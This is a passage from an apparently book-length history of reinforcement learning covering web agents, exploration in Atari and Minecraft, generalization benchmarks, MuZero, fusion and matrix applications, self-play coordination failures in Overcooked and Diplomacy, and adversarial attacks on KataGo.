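The browser tasks belonged to World of Bits, a project that Shi, Karpathy and colleagues described in a 2017 paper of the same name. The project's small version had 80 simple tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. For the full version, crowdworkers wrote questions that could be answered on real websites and recorded themselves finding the answers. The researchers saved each site's traffic so that agents could practise on an unchanging copy. Agents trained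 by imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

Years later, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers, told Patel that the whole period of reinforcement learning on games was "a misstep", and one that OpenAI had made too. He had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and had wanted an agent that could do office work, but he now thought his web agent had been "way too early, so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, he said, so it uses a great deal of computing power and learns nothing. In his view, researchers needed a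 language model first. Karpathy was speaking with hindsight, but the 2016 results had already suggested the same problem, because agents learned some browser tasks only with the help of human recordings.

### Twelve steps and one reward

Simple arithmetic shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that booking a flight takes 12 steps, each step offers 10 choices, and only one of them is right. The agent gets a reward only for a finished booking. If each choice is right with probability p, then

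chance of success = p¹²

An agent that chooses at random has p = 0.1 and succeeds once in a trillion tries. If a prior lets the agent choose the right step half the time, it succeeds about once in 4,096 tries. The table assumes that each step takes one second.

| Chance of a right choice at each step | Tries per success, on average | Time per success on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000,000,000 | 380,000 years |
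| 50% | 4,096 | 14 hours |
| 60% | 459 | 92 minutes |
| 90% | 3.5 | 42 seconds |

A thousand computers would reduce the random agent's wait for a nonzero reward to 380 years. The agent would learn nothing in that time, because every attempt would receive a reward of 0, which its value function already predicted.

Progress speeds up once an agent starts to succeed. On a twelve-step task, an agent that improves from 50 to 60 per cent reliability at each step succeeds about nine times as often, and so has about nine times as many good examples to learn from. A moderately good prior can therefore allow reinforcement learning to finish a task that it otherwise could not begin. Shunyu Yao, who worked on language agents, later argued that the early projects had lacked such priors.

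Real tasks are more forgiving than this example because they often allow several routes and let the user undo a mistake, but they also offer more choices. In the flight-booking task used in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, a page had about 100 elements, the instructions could combine details in more than 14 million ways, and most attempts produced no learning signal.

A designer could reward every right step instead. The agent would then need about 10 tries to find each one, or 120 in all, as long as it remembered the steps it had already found. But someone would have to know the steps and write a check for each one, then do the same for the next website.

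### How many levels an agent needs

An agent that does find rewards may still learn only the examples it has practised on, which researchers call overfitting. Atari games were a poor test for it, because researchers trained and tested agents on the same screens.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure the problem. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the OpenAI researchers could train agents on a fixed number of levels and test them on others from the same program. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network of the kind used for Atari and by a deeper one.

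| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of new ones. Even after training on 16,000 levels, the small network still did slightly better on those than on new ones. Results were worse in other games. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

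The next year OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In one experiment the researchers imitated the usual Atari set-up by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had "learned almost nothing" about the game in general.

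This weakness was somewhat less visible in Dota and StarCraft. OpenAI Five always played on the same map, and AlphaStar on a handful, so most of the variety came from their opponents. A web agent's environment varies more, because every site has its own layout and sites change without notice.

Overfitting could be reduced, though. Larger networks did better on new levels, and so did agents trained with more randomness. Training on many levels also helped with exploration. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a single hard level in each of eight games, the agents' average reward was zero after 200 million steps. Agents trained on many levels could learn from the easy ones first and apply what they learned to harder ones.

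The remedy was therefore a lot of varied practice. A short program can generate 10,000 levels of a platform game, but generating 10,000 realistic websites, each with working rewards, would have been a huge project in 2017. The agents in these experiments also only had to handle new layouts of a game whose rules they had already learned, which is a much weaker kind of generality than OpenAI wanted from Universe.

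### The last Atari games

The best-known test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. Algorithms that did very well at most Atari games often scored nothing on it. Two methods eventually overcame this problem without using recordings of human play.

The first came from researchers at Uber. In January 2019, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. The researchers expanded the work in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which attributes earlier failures to agents forgetting promising places they had reached and taking random actions on the way back, so that they rarely arrived.

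Go-Explore avoids both problems with a simple loop:

1. Choose a saved state of the game, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Go straight back to it by restoring the simulator.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Shrink each new screen to a coarse picture, and save the state if no similar picture is in the archive, or if the new route to it is better.

In the flight-booking example, Go-Explore's approach is like saving one's place after every right step, which reduces a trillion tries to about 120. The analogy overstates the benefit, because Go-Explore saves any new-looking state, whether or not it is a step in the right direction. In Montezuma's Revenge, though, reaching a new-looking room usually is progress.

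The loop produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second stage therefore trains a network on the best lists, as if they were human demonstrations, in a version of the game that sometimes behaves unpredictably. The trained network averaged 43,791 points, compared with 4,753 for an average person. When the researchers set Go-Explore to record the character's position, room and keys, its networks averaged 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of several shelves, two of them behind latched doors. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames of that task, while Go-Explore's policies succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

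DeepMind's solution was Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) describe in *Agent57*. It was the first deep RL system to exceed the standard human score on all 57 Atari games. The agent rewards itself for novelty:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty

Novelty is high when the screen differs from what the agent has seen earlier in the same game and over its whole training. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount factor, and a controller chooses which to use for each game it plays. The controller can favour policies that seek novelty at first, then switch to policies that collect points. It can also vary how far ahead the agent plans, from roughly 100 to 10,000 steps. Skiing requires planning far ahead because the player learns the time penalty for each missed gate only at the end of the run.

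Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) described a modified Agent57 that passed the human score in every game within 390 million frames, which is still about 75 days of play.

Ecoffet and colleagues objected that DeepMind had tested Agent57 under easier, mostly predictable conditions. Kapturowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, objected that Go-Explore's way of shrinking screens was highly specific to Atari. Both criticisms seem fair. The main version of Go-Explore also needs a simulator that can return to any earlier moment, which an agent cannot do after it has sent a real email or paid for a flight.

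Researchers in the 2016 survey had expected AI to beat professional testers at all Atari games in about 2025, so Agent57 arguably reached that milestone five years early. But success on all 57 games did not lead to an agent for other tasks. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each.

### Three years of looking for a diamond

Minecraft was a harder test because it has no fixed levels. The game generates a large new world of blocks each time, and players explore it and make tools from what they gather. To get a diamond, they have to cut down a tree, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. They then need a stone pickaxe to mine iron, which they smelt to make the iron pickaxe that can break diamond ore.

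An annual contest called MineRL challenged researchers to train an agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed it in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, and supplied more than 60 million pairs of situations and actions recorded from people playing. The organizers wanted general methods that needed little practice, so they banned hand-written behaviour and retrained the finalists' agents from random parameters, limiting each to 8 million frames (about 110 hours of play). Agents earned a reward the first time they obtained each item on the way to a diamond, and later items were worth more.

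Nobody got a diamond in 2019, although the contest received 662 submissions. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best team's agent reached the second-to-last prerequisite. The top seven teams all used the human recordings, unlike the teams in eighth and ninth place. The second-place team scored 42.4 by imitation alone, without any practice in the game, while the ninth-place team scored 7.9 with PPO and no human data.

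By 2021 no agent had found a diamond under these rules, so the organizers added an easier track with no limits on training or hand-written code. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, report that the winning agent in that track found diamonds in 21 of 100 games. Its team trained it with PPO on 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the limit in the research track. They also designed 20 useful actions from their knowledge of Minecraft, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward. Another team wrote rules for everything except chopping down trees, and its agent found a diamond in 10 per cent of games.

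Kanervisto and colleagues explain why the research agents did so badly. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player has to put down a crafting table, look at it and choose the right command. This happens only once in a game, so an agent gets very little practice at it, though a programmer can write the rule in one line. Finding and walking to a tree is hard to program, but it comes up often enough for an agent to learn.

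In the research track, pretraining on text helped with a task that involved no text, a small result that looks more important now than it did then. The third-place team started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web text, and trained it to imitate Minecraft players. It learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that started from random parameters, though its final score was only 14.4. The contest had scrambled the observations and actions to remove any readable meaning, so the model could not have used any information about Minecraft from its training text.

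In June 2022, OpenAI used imitation on a much larger scale with Video PreTraining (VPT). The internet has many Minecraft videos, but they do not show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their keys and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer the actions from the video. This is easier than deciding what to do, because the network can see what happened next. The first network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and OpenAI trained a second network on it to imitate the players.

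After further training by reinforcement learning, VPT made a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes, in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent close to human play while it improved. An agent trained by the same reinforcement learning from a random network earned almost no reward.

DreamerV3, a system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without the human examples that earlier results had suggested were necessary. It used the same settings as for many other tasks. Its developers presented it in January 2023 and published the work in Nature in 2025. The system learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action and how much reward will follow. Its policy then practises mostly inside those predictions, so it learns a great deal from each real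 step in the game.

DreamerV3 is good evidence that learning from scratch could work in open worlds, but it had help that a web agent would not get. Its developers gave it a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond in Minecraft. They also made blocks break faster, because an agent acting at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. Training took 100 million steps, about two months of play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second, and produced a network that could play only Minecraft.

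Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), went back to human data, this time so that it could train without playing the real game. It learned its world model from recordings of people playing, then practised by reinforcement learning inside that model. When tested in the real game, it found a diamond in about 0.7 per cent of attempts. That rate is low, but the approach could suit robots and other systems for which live practice is slow or dangerous.

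### Hand-written bots in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player descends through a dungeon to fetch an amulet and then has to get out. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is permanent. Much of the difficulty comes from needing to know facts about the game, such as that touching a cockatrice with bare hands turns the player to stone. People usually learn these facts from other players' guides, but an agent that starts from scratch has to discover them by dying.

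The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge allowed both learned agents and hand-written bots. The hand-written bots won, and the best of them had more than four times the median score of the best neural agents, according to the organizers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022). No entry came close to finishing the game. NetHack runs quickly on a computer, so the lack of a fast simulator does not explain why the learned agents lost.

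Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, then tried to find out what the neural agents lacked. They modified the winning bot to record which strategy it was using at each moment, and used it to generate a large set of demonstrations. A network that learned from these and had a separate level for choosing strategies scored 127 per cent more than earlier neural agents that had learned only from recorded games. Among agents that could also practise in the game, the improvement was 25 per cent. The new agent was still well behind the best bots and human players, and the researchers found that larger networks and more data alone would not close the gap.

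These results are evidence about networks trained specifically for NetHack with the methods of 2021 to 2023. They provide little evidence about how well a language model that has read the players' guides would play.

### XLand

DeepMind's XLand, presented in July 2021, is the strongest case for generality from reinforcement learning alone. It is a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of each game. A goal might be to put a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid, keep an opponent in view, or hold a cube while another player tries to take it. Some games have one player, and others have several who compete or cooperate.

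The agents started without human data and received their goals in a simple coded form. By the end, they had trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. A program matched the tasks to each agent's ability by dropping those that were too easy or too hard, so that the agent always had something it could learn from. New generations of agents began by imitating the best agents of the previous generation. In effect, DeepMind had combined the varied practice that results from CoinRun and Procgen suggested agents needed with the steady increase in difficulty that self-play had provided in Go.

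DeepMind then tested the agents on games they had never seen, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned at least some reward in every test game that a person could solve. When an agent had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it reached a state that satisfied the goal, a crude but general strategy. With about 30 minutes of further training, the agents could also learn some difficult new games that agents starting from scratch could not. A successor in 2023 adapted to new XLand tasks within a few attempts, about as fast as people did.

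This is real transfer, much broader than anything OpenAI Five or AlphaStar had shown. It comes closer than any other result of the period to the agent OpenAI had wanted from Universe. But every test game used the same physics, the same kinds of object and goals built from the same small vocabulary. Earning some reward is also a lower standard than playing well. The simulator could always check whether the sphere was near the pyramid, so it could calculate a reward for any goal the program generated.

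It is hard to see how the agents could have used their skills outside XLand. They could not read a sentence, and they had no way to learn there what a flight or an email was. DeepMind could have kept adding objects and rules, but it would have had to simulate every part of the real world that the agents were meant to learn about.

### Web agents up to 2022

Research on web tasks continued on a small scale after World of Bits. The usual remedy for sparse reward was to train the agent first to mimic human demonstrations, as Liu, Guu and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). They instead used demonstrations to limit what the agent would try. If a person clicked on a text box and then typed something, the agent had to do the same kinds of thing in the same order, but it could choose the box and the text. In the 12-step example,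 this reduced the number of choices at each step without specifying the right one.

The group also extended the small World of Bits tasks into the benchmark MiniWoB++, which became the standard test for web agents. Its tasks take place on tiny web pages, and a program checks whether the agent has succeeded, so researchers could use reinforcement learning once they had a way to find the first successes.

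In 2022 DeepMind reached roughly human performance on MiniWoB++ with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. It paid 77 people to record about 2.4 million demonstrations of the tasks, and trained a network to copy their keyboard and mouse actions. Imitation alone solved about a third of the tasks, and reinforcement learning then raised the success rate above 90 per cent. The agent received the page's underlying structure as well as its pixels, and did much worse without the structure.

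Both parts of the training were necessary, because the demonstrations made successes common enough for reinforcement learning to begin, and reinforcement learning supplied most of the final skill. Kurenkov had recommended this order in 2018, and both AlphaStar and VPT had followed it. But the training used 2.4 million demonstrations for about a hundred toy tasks, or more than 20,000 per task, and nobody could collect that many for every website. When OpenAI returned to the problem with its ChatGPT agent, whose computer-use project was codenamed "World of Bits 2", it started from a pretrained model and used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power, according to The Decoder.

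## Where learning from scratch succeeded and where self-play failed, 2019 to 2022

Reinforcement learning continued to advance as a method between 2019 and 2022, despite its record in robotics, in Minecraft and on the web. Systems that learned without human examples mastered board games without knowing the rules, controlled the plasma in a fusion experiment, beat champion drivers in a racing game and found faster ways to multiply matrices. Four-legged robots also learned to cross rough ground. All these systems had a simulator or game to practise in and a score that a computer could calculate. Progress was much slower where an agent had to work with people or use its skill for something new.

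### Learning the rules

AlphaZero used the rules of its game in three ways during a search: to compute the position after a move, to list the legal replies and to recognize the end of the game. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a model that it learned from experience. The model has three parts:

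s₀ = h(recent observations)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. From a hidden state, f produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did from a board position. The tree search works much as before, but it steps through hidden states instead of real positions. Training compares the model's predictions over five moves with the rewards, results and search probabilities from real play, so a hidden state needs to contain only what matters for choosing moves and doesn't have to resemble a board.

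MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On the 57 Atari games it reached a median of 2,041 per cent of the human score after 20 billion frames, or about ten and a half years of play. The previous record, 1,921 per cent, had taken almost twice as many frames. A more efficient version, which searched its old games again with its newest network, reached 731 per cent after 200 million frames. Rainbow had reached 231 per cent after the same number of frames. These medians do not show performance on the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored zero.

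Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared MuZero's learned model with the real rules, which AlphaZero used. In Go, MuZero trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but it still played as well as AlphaZero when both had ten seconds. In Atari, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

MuZero learned its model from a huge number of real games, so it still needed a fast simulator to play them in. The model also predicted only one outcome for each action, and the method did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

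### Plasma and matrices

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research whose magnetic coils keep a very hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, away from the walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to control all 19 coils of a Swiss tokamak. Ten thousand times a second, the network read about 90 magnetic measurements and set the coils' voltages. Engineers usually build several controllers for this job and have to redo much of the work to change the plasma's shape.

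The reward at each step was a number between 0 and 1 that depended on how closely the plasma's current, position and outline matched their targets. The policy typically trained for one to three days on 5,000 copies of a physics simulator. As OpenAI had done for its robot hand, the researchers randomly varied quantities they were unsure of, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. They also penalized the policy for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

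The policy then ran on the real machine without further training. In a basic test lasting about a second, the researchers aimed to keep the current within 5,000 amperes of its target and the outline within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably have done this too, but only after a great deal of engineering. They had needed to change only the starting conditions and the reward.

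The tokamak suited reinforcement learning better than the robot hand did. Physicists have good equations for how magnetic fields shape a plasma, each simulated attempt lasted a second at most, and a formula gave a score at every step. The simulator was essential because past experiments contained little or no data on new plasma shapes. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied deep RL to another fusion problem in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*.

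DeepMind's AlphaTensor had an even better simulator because its task was pure arithmetic. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (square tables of numbers) usually takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

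Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for better methods into a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simpler array that represents one ordinary multiplication, and the player loses one point for each move. If the player reaches an array of zeros in R moves, those moves form a correct method with R multiplications.

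AlphaTensor, which is based on AlphaZero, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices using 47 multiplications. This method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

The main difficulty was the number of possible moves, more than 10¹² in most of the interesting cases, so the search considered only a sample suggested by the network. Fawzi and colleagues also trained the network on solved examples, which were easy to make by picking random moves and adding up the arrays to get a puzzle with a known solution. Training on these examples together with the real problem worked much better than training on either alone. One network handled every matrix size up to five, and what it learned from one size helped with others, although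 this transfer was within a single kind of problem.

### Racing against people

Racing suited the method less well, because people judge part of the result. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that Sony trained to play a realistic PlayStation racing game. The game runs only in real time, so Sony used 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars on each. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and lost some for leaving it, hitting a wall or skidding.

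GT Sophy learned to get around a track in a few hours and was faster than 95 per cent of human players within a day or two. It then trained for at least another nine days, and drove for more than 45,000 hours in total, to gain the last few tenths of a second. In July 2021 it beat three of the world's best drivers in time trials. But in a team race that month, four top drivers beat four copies of GT Sophy by 86 points to 70. Sony enlarged the network and improved the training, and GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

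Collisions were hard to score because human stewards decide who deserves a penalty, and their rules leave a lot to judgement. When Wurman and colleagues tried making the penalty depend on blame, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, so the final version lost reward for any collision, whoever caused it. A retired competitive driver also helped the researchers identify important situations that rarely come up by chance, such as overtaking from an opponent's slipstream, which they then set up for the agent to practise.

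GT Sophy learned without human demonstrations but with a lot of human advice about what to reward and practise. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), large pretrained models design the reward from a written description of the desired driving. Players can now race against Sophy in Gran Turismo 7, but it is still a specialist policy and not a general agent, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

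Simple self-play did not prepare GT Sophy to race against people. A human driver may brake for a corner slightly earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself may hit the back of the car and get a penalty. Sony added older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers to the training races. AlphaGo Zero had not needed such variety to beat people, because in Go a player's mistake can only help the other player.

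### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. A suitable self-play algorithm for such a game approaches an equilibrium strategy, which will not lose on average if the game is balanced. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind with enough computing power and memory. They count Dota 2 as one of these games because the members of OpenAI's team shared all their information and so acted as one player.

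This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate one reason with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, a program chooses a move that should earn it 3 points against a good opponent, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The program chooses a move that should earn 8 points, but if its partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible result.

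Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake, because a game may have several equilibria that don't mix. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose that strategies (a, b) form one equilibrium and (a′, b′) another, and let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to keep low. Then

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b)

The steps hold because, in order, a is a best reply to b, b′ to a′, a′ to b′, and b to a. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Two programs that have separately learned different equilibria can therefore play each other without either getting less than its equilibrium payoff.

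In one cooperative game, two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and receive a reward of 1. Otherwise they collide and receive 0. If a partner steps left with probability q, stepping left earns q on average and stepping right earns 1 − q.

Suppose both partners in pair A begin training with a 55 per cent chance of stepping left. Stepping left then earns 0.55 on average and stepping right 0.45, so training makes left more likely, and eventually both partners always step left. Pair B begins at 45 per cent and learns to step right every time.

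| Who meets | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Two members of pair A | 1 |
| Two members of pair B | 1 |
| One member of each pair | 0 |
| Two people who choose at random | 0.5 |

Both pairs have learned the game perfectly, but a mixed pair does worse than two people who have learned nothing. More self-play would only strengthen each habit. If a task had ten such choices, each equally likely to go either way in training, two separately trained partners would agree on all ten in only one of 1,024 cases.

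Researchers had already seen this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable. The code worked well between the agents, but no human partner would have understood it immediately.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. They built five kitchens, most of which required the cooks to coordinate their movements or plans. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves.

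For comparison, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train another agent to work with that network. They recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

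One kitchen was built around a ring-shaped path, much like the corridor in the example. The self-play agents usually went around it in only one direction, and kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the person gave in. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, and waited by it while their human partner filled the other.

Training with imitations of people gave a smaller advantage in the user study than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people had worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. They acknowledged that practice in a wider range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without any model of human behaviour.

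Later work gave this idea some support. Some researchers trained an agent with a population of different self-play partners, so that it couldn't rely on one set of habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that an agent trained for a wide range of conventions outscored the average for people playing with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen, although the study had only 25 users. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a population-trained agent that ruined its partner's tomato soup by adding onions. The agent had trained only with partners that made the highest-scoring soups, never with one that preferred tomatoes regardless of score.

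### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and can show their intentions only through their moves.

Early neural agents for Diplomacy learned mostly from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained theirs on more than 150,000 of them before using self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built DORA, an agent that used no human data. It worked somewhat like AlphaZero, but looked only one turn ahead and computed an approximate equilibrium for the simultaneous moves.

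DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, although a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn. It scored 87 per cent in 26 games against top players, or 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. The results were very different in the seven-player game. The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. A score of 14.3 per cent, or one seventh, would mean equal strength. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games.

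| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method and differed only in their random starting numbers, but each did badly among copies of the other, much like the two pairs in the corridor. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that when one unit supports another's attack, the support order must match the attack order exactly. Several choices of who attacks and who supports may be equally good, but the attack will fail if the players expect different ones.

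Self-play can succeed with more than two players, even without a guarantee. It had already produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have much less need to cooperate.

For their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, the researchers kept self-play close to human habits. During training, each player tried to maximize

expected score − λ × difference from human play

where a network trained on human games defines human play, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, so that some stayed very close to human habits and others cared more about winning. Diplodocus itself played with a low λ. It could therefore predict fairly human opponents and respond with stronger moves than they would have chosen. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty, mainly to help it explore, but in Diplomacy the penalty also kept the agent compatible with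 people.

Starting from human play was not enough by itself. An agent that started this way but trained without the penalty scored 15 per cent against a mixed group of programs, only slightly better than DORA's 13 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, while DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly played much better than DORA in games with people.

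In the full game, players negotiate in private messages, and nothing in self-play from scratch would lead an agent to use English. Meta presented Cicero in November 2022. It combined planning like that used in Diplodocus with a language model trained on text from the internet and messages from human Diplomacy games. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than one game. Reinforcement learning helped it choose its moves, but its language and its model of how people play both came from human data.

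### Beating superhuman Go programs

Self-play does have a guarantee in Go, but only for a program that has reached an equilibrium. Real programs approximate one, and beating every available opponent doesn't show how close they are. Bakhtin and colleagues had tested this by training a new agent solely to beat the two-player version of DORA. That version was superhuman, but the new agent won about 90 per cent of games against it.

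In 2022 another group did the same to KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. An early attacker got the program to pass too soon, which lost it the game under the scoring rules the researchers used. A later attacker won over 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

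In the later attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong amateur should see the danger, and amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, which plays normal Go badly. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without help from a computer.

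KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but strong players rarely create positions of this kind, so its network had little chance to learn to judge them. The search didn't correct the mistake, because it used the same network to evaluate the positions it reached.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the circular trick.

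KataGo is still strong despite these results. It beats any human who plays normally, and the attackers could practise against a copy that never changed. But AlphaGo Zero's victories had shown how well self-play works against ordinary opponents, and people could easily mistake that for a complete understanding of Go. The difference between the two matters more for an agent that has to deal with people trying to cheat it.

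### Hide-and-seek and transfer

Ilya Sutskever hoped in 2018 that skills from self-play would prove useful for other tasks. OpenAI tested this the next year with simulated agents that played hide-and-seek in an area containing walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned reward when they could see a hider. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

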